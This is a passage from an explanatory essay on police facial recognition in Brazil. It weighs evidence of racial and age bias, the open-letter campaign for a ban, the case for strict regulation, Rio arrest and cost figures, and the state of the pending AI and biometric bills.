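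Each group's share of arrests can show who bears the system's consequences, which matters whether or not the software is biased. Thallita Lima, who coordinates research at O Panóptico, points out in *Surveillance Algorithms* that the reference database reflects a mostly Black prison population. Her argument applies to mistakes as well as to correct arrests. People tend to look more like strangers from their own racial group than like strangers from other groups, so a Black passer-by has more potential false matches on a mostly Black watchlist than a white passer-by. Black people could then face more false alerts even if the software compared every pair of faces equally well.

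Souza and colleagues cite a report by Condege, the national council of chief public defenders, for the claim that 83% of people wrongly jailed through "biometric" facial recognition were Black. But they explain later in the same article that the report describes victims identifying suspects from photographs selected by people, not algorithms. Some victims had seen the offender only in the dark. In the Condege data, the average wrongful imprisonment lasted nine months, and about 9% of the records did not give the person's race.

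In photo identification, a victim looks at pictures, often from an album of suspects, and picks one, without the cameras, templates or thresholds used in facial recognition. Agência Brasil's *Tiago Vianna Gomes, 28 anos, foi preso duas vezes* reports that prosecutors charged Gomes, whose picture was in such an album, with robbery nine times based only on his photograph. Courts had acquitted him in all seven cases that had ended. The Rio public defender's office included his story in a study of 242 prosecutions involving photo identification.

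The 83% is evidence of racial bias in how people choose and recognise photographs. It is only indirectly relevant to facial recognition, because a mistaken photo identification can lead to a warrant, and a camera can then find the innocent person named on it. The software would be working as intended, as in the case of the Bahia guard.

### What tests of the software show

Testing an algorithm for racial bias requires photographs of people whose identity and race the researchers already know. Researchers compare how often the algorithm wrongly matches two different people, or fails to recognise the same person, in each group. Miguel cites the best-known result, from a 2018 MIT Media Lab study, which found error rates of up to 34.7% for Black women and below 1% for white men. The study tested programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It was good evidence that some commercial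 face software worked badly for darker-skinned women, but it did not measure false matches against a watchlist.

According to O Jacaré, the study by CESeC and the public defenders cites error rates 10 to 100 times higher for Black, Indigenous and Asian people than for white people. NIST, the American standards agency, found gaps of this size in 2019 when it measured false positives in comparisons of two photographs. It also found that the gap varied greatly between algorithms and was small for some. Applying this result to a Brazilian police system therefore requires knowing which algorithm the system uses, but LAPIN often had trouble finding out who supplied the components.

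In the most recent Brazilian test, researchers at Unicamp, a university in São Paulo state, tried three neural network designs. All three failed on the same faces, according to the computer scientist Nina da Hora (2026) in *Estudo brasileiro examina falhas dos sistemas atuais de reconhecimento facial*. Da Hora calls this "computational epistemicide", from a word for the destruction of a people's knowledge.

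Because more than one design failed, a police force may not be able to solve the problem by changing supplier. The shared failures suggest a shared cause, perhaps training photographs that include too few people of some groups, or poor lighting in the test images. The result is a reason to test any system on Brazilian faces before police use it, but it does not give the error rate of a system already in use, which also depends on the threshold, the cameras and the operators.

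Facial recognition should be tested for age bias as well as racial bias. Older people face an error rate five times higher in facial biometrics, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Idosos enfrentam taxa de erro cinco vezes maior em biometria facial* (2026). The article's example is a woman whose illness changed her face, and the software seems to fail to recognise her as herself. This differs from the error in São Paulo, where Smart Sampa recognised the 80-year-old retiree as someone else.

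Smart Sampa could in principle provide the field evidence that laboratory tests lack. Morando says that the system "has no prejudice", while Amarilis Costa, a lawyer who co-wrote a critical report on it, told AFP that missing racial data make it impossible to know. Costa is right, because the city takes race from the warrant, which gave none for more than half of the people arrested over the year. Race was available for only 23 of the 59 wrong-face cases, and 15 of those 23 people were Black. That is 65%, compared with about 60% of the arrests with race recorded, but with only 23 people the difference is too small to be meaningful. The warrant also describes the person police were looking for, so the 15 are probably the fugitives and not the people police detained by mistake.

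## The campaign for a ban, and the case for regulation instead

Picolo has published little under her own name on whether Brazil should ban facial recognition. The clearest position linked to her is in LAPIN and CESeC's 2024 transparency study, which called for a ban, especially in public security, according to Biometric Update. In 2022, LAPIN had signed an open letter calling for police to stop using the technology altogether. Supporters of regulation answer that the cameras find fugitives and that strict rules could prevent the worst abuses. Congress has so far leaned towards letting police use the cameras under conditions.

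### What Picolo, LAPIN and their allies have asked for

The 2024 study's call for a ban does not follow from its transparency results alone. If an authority hides its error figures, the obvious remedy is to make it publish them. The case for a ban also requires showing that agencies would evade a duty to publish, or that the technology does too much harm even when everyone can see how it works. The study seems to rely on the second argument, since it describes facial recognition as a risky technology that makes mass surveillance easier.

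It is unclear whether Picolo would accept strict limits on police as a compromise. The Coalizão Direitos na Rede, whose AI working group she has coordinated, has sometimes asked for a ban and sometimes for limits, but its positions are not necessarily hers.

LAPIN's own commitment is easier to establish. It signed Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Carta aberta pelo banimento total do uso das tecnologias digitais* (2022), an open letter dated 8 March and the founding text of the campaign "Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira" ("Take my face out of your sights"). CESeC and Access Now signed too. In June the coalition emailed the letter to the Senate's commission of jurists on AI, whose draft became the basis of PL 2338/2023. (The Senate's mail system marked it as possible spam.) The signatories made five demands:

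1. Every level of government should prohibit facial recognition in public security, including systems supplied by private companies.
2. Governments should stop existing projects, even those with only a secondary security purpose, and help people whose rights the systems violated to seek redress.
3. Governments should publish impact reports on each project from conception to shutdown, with its costs, stops, arrests and rates of false positives and false negatives. The ANPD should require these reports where necessary.
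4. Companies should refuse to supply the technology for public security, and banks and development agencies should refuse to fund it.
5. Public defenders, prosecutors and the ANPD should work for the ban, in court if necessary.

The third demand would be just as useful to someone who wanted to keep the cameras.

On 21 June 2022, the day after that email, 50 state deputies and city councillors from 12 states and the Federal District introduced bills to ban facial recognition in public spaces. The bills came from a separate campaign, #SaiDaMinhaCara ("Get out of my face"), and LAPIN is not among the organisers that Brasil de Fato names. Pablo Nunes of CESeC said the organisers had written a model bill and offered it to legislators across the country. The São Paulo version would forbid the state from acquiring, developing or using the technology, or using information derived from it. By 2023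 more than 50 organisations were working for a total ban on facial recognition in public security, according to the surveillance research network Lavits (2023).

In 2024 the coalition supported the general AI bill but wanted the bill to ban facial recognition in public security and criminal justice, according to Biometric Update's *As Brazil debates AI bill, calls for facial recognition bans emerge*. In a submission that May, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and its allies asked Congress to forbid developing and distributing the banned systems as well as using them. A ban on use alone would presumably still let a company build such a system in Brazil and sell it abroad.

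### Why a ban and not a moratorium

In *The Problem of Automated Facial Recognition Technologies in Brazil* (2021), the lawyers Souza and Zanatta separate two arguments against the technology. The argument from bias is that the software makes more mistakes with some groups, which leads to unjust arrests in a country with a racist criminal justice system. This argument supports a pause until the software improves. The argument from oppression is that facial recognition damages civil liberties even when it works perfectly, because people behave differently when they suspect someone is watching. Souza and Zanatta take the second argument from the American scholars Evan Selinger and Woodrow Hartzog, and compare the ban it calls for to the one on landmines.

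They found that Brazilian groups had so far argued mostly from the technology's bias and had not made a full case for a ban. The open letter made that case a year later. Its signatories still cite errors and racism, but they reject a moratorium because they think the technology's problems cannot be separated from its use. Their case has three main premises.

The first argument is that constant, indiscriminate surveillance is itself a violation of rights. The signatories say it treats everyone as guilty and may frighten people away from protests. The best reply is that a police officer who has memorised photographs of wanted people may look at every face in a station, and few would say this violates the travellers' rights. Software that deletes the template of every non-matching face within seconds does much the same. However, an officer soon forgets the faces, while a large network that keeps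 them can reconstruct a person's movements over months. The strength of the reply therefore depends largely on whether the system deletes its data and whether outsiders can check that it does, since protesters who can't check may stay at home even if the data is deleted.

Biometric Update notes that facial recognition helped identify people who stormed federal buildings in Brasília in January 2023. Many Brazilians would consider this a good use, but the same software can also identify peaceful demonstrators.

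The second premise is that fixing the errors would make things worse for persecuted groups, because accurate software would make them easier to find and follow. If this is right, it supports a ban however accurate the software becomes, unlike the argument from bias. But the premise leaves out the people whom better software would help, such as Gildeane Santos, whom police in Aracaju surrounded after a false match. The premise is most persuasive to someone who expects a future government to use the cameras against a particular group. That fear is reasonable in a former military dictatorship, because even a trustworthy government cannot choose who will control the cameras after it.

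The third premise is that no technical or legal safeguard can completely remove the danger. This is true, but it is also true of police guns and wiretaps, which Brazil regulates rather than bans. The case for a ban therefore also depends on the signatories' claim that the potential for abuse is too great and the consequences too grave.

Some of the best evidence for that claim comes from a supporter of regulation. In *Regulating facial recognition in Latin America*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Caeiro (2022) points to Brazil's wiretapping law. Experts have praised its safeguards, yet the authorities approved 21,925 phone taps during the protests against the 2014 World Cup. In Buenos Aires, officials reportedly ran nine million searches between April 2019 and March 2022 under a facial recognition scheme for finding fugitives. Argentina's justice minister said these were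 identity checks for public services, such as vaccination. The courts suspended the system in April 2022 after finding irregular use of biometric data.

### What strict regulation would allow

Caeiro still prefers regulation. She suggests that governments pause their systems until they have proper safeguards, and then allow facial recognition in public spaces only for serious crimes or life-threatening emergencies. A judge or another independent body would normally have to authorise each use. Governments could not use the technology for routine live identification or to pursue petty offenders. They would also have to publish performance data checked by outsiders and compensate people who were wrongly identified.

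Her main argument is that some safeguards are better than none. This is a good reason to prefer regulation to what Brazil has now, but it does not show that regulation is better than a ban. To conclude that, one has to believe either that a ban has little chance of passing or that the arrests it would prevent are worth the risks of facial recognition. Caeiro relies mostly on the first. She thinks fear of crime has made voters in the region more willing to accept harsh measures, though she knew of no poll on facial recognition in Brazil or Argentina.

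Her rules would also end most current police uses of live identification in Brazil, so on this point she is closer to the signatories of the open letter than to the police.

The Federal Public Defender's Office (DPU) and CESeC proposed their own safeguards in 2025. According to O Jacaré, these include regular independent audits, time limits on storing biometric data, more control over private operators, and a judge's permission before investigators use information from facial recognition. Requiring permission for each live alert would be hard, because a fugitive would have left the station before the judge read the request. A judge could instead approve a watchlist for a particular place and period.

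Nunes told Brasil de Fato in 2022 that his group wanted a ban, so CESeC probably sees these safeguards as second best. Wanting a ban is consistent with preferring audited cameras to unaudited ones.

Supporters of regulation can add that a police force willing to ignore limits might ignore a ban too. But a ban is easier to check, because an auditor can establish a violation by finding the software running, or a contract for it, whereas checking limits requires knowing how operators handled each alert.

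### Whether the cameras catch criminals or reduce crime

The signatories say that even proven benefits would not justify scanning everyone in a public space. Most voters and legislators would probably want to know how large the benefits are. The most detailed police evidence is in *Reconhecimento Facial*, the 2026 study by four Rio military police officers, which follows 1,312 alerts in the centre of Rio in 2024:

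| What happened after the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Police did not find the person | 753 | 57% |
| Police arrested the person | 248 | 19% |
| Police stopped the person but found no open warrant | 139 | 11% |
| Police stopped the wrong person | 106 | 8% |
| The system produced no image | 58 | 4% |
| Police released the person because of election rules | 8 | 1% |

About half of the 501 stops ended in an arrest. Of the 248 people arrested, 13 were wanted for homicide or femicide and 42 for robbery, and those arrests would matter to victims' families. But 148, or 60%, were arrested for unpaid child support.

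The officers conclude that facial recognition is 309 times as effective as traditional stops. Patrols in the same part of the city caught 86 fugitives by stopping 53,218 people, or one for every 618 stops, compared with one for every two stops with the cameras. This gives even people who care mainly about civil liberties a reason to favor the technology, because at the cameras' rate police could have caught those 86 people with about 174 stops and left some 53,000 others alone.

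But patrols stop people for many reasons other than warrants, and the comparison leaves out everyone the cameras scanned. The benefit to passers-by also depends on police making fewer ordinary stops, and the study does not show that they did. Its figure measures arrests per stop and does not measure crime.

Police stopped the wrong person in 21% of stops, compared with about 2% in São Paulo's figures, although the two forces may count differently. The officers argue that releasing such people at once cancels any violation of their rights. They treat the stop itself as harmless, which the people stopped in Aracaju would dispute. The study also counts as fugitives the 753 people whom police did not find, although nobody checked who they were. If the software was wrong about them as often as it was about the people police stopped, about 160 of them were the wrong people.

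The 248 arrests that began with a camera were also not necessarily all extra ones. Police in the area carried out 699 arrest warrants in 2024, the most in a series that starts in 2012. Without those 248 arrests, the total would have been 451, well below the 2016 to 2019 average of 603 a year. Police might have caught some of the same people anyway, or the alerts may have drawn officers away from other searches. The 2024 total is about 100 above that pre-pandemic average, and further above the totals for the pandemic years, when arrests fell. The officers say that judging the technology's impact will take several more years of data.

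In Salvador, the capital of Bahia, O Panóptico found no significant change in street robberies or attacks on life. This is evidence against politicians' promises that the cameras will make streets much safer, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit. To use invented figures, suppose that a city has 30,000 street robberies a year and that each robber arrested would have committed ten more that year. If the cameras led police to 42 robbers, as in central Rio, the arrests would prevent 420 robberies. Ordinary variation from year to year could easily hide that 1.4% fall.

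Another weakness of comparing crime before and after the cameras arrived is that gang conflicts, police numbers and the pandemic also affect crime. If crime would otherwise have risen, the cameras could have reduced it even though the rate stayed flat. A difference-in-differences study like the one on São Paulo would help, but only if, without the cameras, crime would have changed in the same way in the cities with cameras and the comparison cities.

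The benefits also have to justify the cost. Bahia has spent R$600 million since 2019, according to Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025), which cites O Panóptico's estimate that this could buy 1,500 ambulances. Dividing the sum by the 1,750 arrests Bahia had reported by 2024 gives about R$340,000 per arrest. The true figure is probably lower, because arrests have presumably continued and some of the money may have paid for ordinary cameras. Even so, this is a lot to spend on finding people, more than half of whom were wanted for minor matters.

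### Where the law stands

The Senate approved PL 2338/2023, the general AI bill, on 10 December 2024, after nearly 200 amendments and a deal between the parties (*Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial*, Brasil de Fato, 2024). Article 13 bans live identification in public spaces, with exceptions. In the June 2024 draft, these included searches for crime victims and missing people, and serious, imminent threats to life, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). The text the Senate approved also allows live identification for executing arrest warrants, the main police use of the technology.

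The coalition objects that the exceptions cover every current police use and that none of the bill's governance rules apply to them. If so, the bill would give police a clear legal basis for a practice it appears to forbid. Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber of Deputies, nevertheless called the Senate's text "too restrictive" in late 2025. The coalition and the Tire Meu Rosto campaign asked him for controls and limits on the technology in a position that Transparência Brasil published that December. They still called its use for mass surveillance unconstitutional but did not repeat the demand for a total ban, perhaps because it had no chance with him.

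The bill then went to the Chamber (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). It was still before a special committee there in March 2026, when CGI.br, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, was pressing for enough time between the rapporteur's new text and the final vote.

The narrower bill, PL 1828/2023, has moved faster. It has passed from the Chamber to the Senate, where it was awaiting referral on 1 September 2026, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2023). It sets general rules for biometric identification by public bodies and operators of essential public services. The bill would allow street cameras but forbid mass surveillance. The signatories of the open letter consider this a contradiction, because they regard scanning every passer-by as mass surveillance. If "mass surveillance" covers only systems that keep a record of everyone,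 police could keep scanning crowds as long as they deleted the faces that did not match.

Until Congress passes one of these bills, the main federal rules are in Portaria 961/2025, a Ministry of Justice order on technology in criminal investigations and police intelligence. Such an order can bind federal forces and set conditions for federal money, but it is a weak substitute for a law because it can't stop a state from buying cameras with its own money, and a later minister can revoke it.

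In August 2026 the ANPD issued an order against facial recognition in Paraná schools, the strongest official action so far (Brasil de Fato, *Uso de reconhecimento facial para registrar presença de alunos é suspenso*, 2026). Lavits had cited these schools three years earlier as an example of how people come to accept the technology as normal. *Blocked in Europe, deployed abroad* (Schmidt and Coelho, March 2026) described teachers scanning their classes with a phone app and traced the software to Europe. A bill by congresswoman Ana Paula Lima, PL 1225/2026, cites that investigation and would ban automatic attendance records, according to the Pulitzer Center (2026).

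Ramiro (2026) points out in *Brazil's Data Protection Agency Faces Landmark Test on Kids and Facial Recognition* that families must keep their children in school to receive Bolsa Família, Brazil's main income support programme. If facial recognition software failed to recognise a child in class and no teacher corrected the record, the family's income could therefore be at risk.

In Paraná, the ANPD objected that schools had less invasive methods, such as a roll call. That objection would be harder to make against police, who can fairly say that such methods won't find a fugitive. Police would still have to justify scanning a whole crowd to find someone who owes child support, but at present the ANPD can do little more than recommend that they do so.
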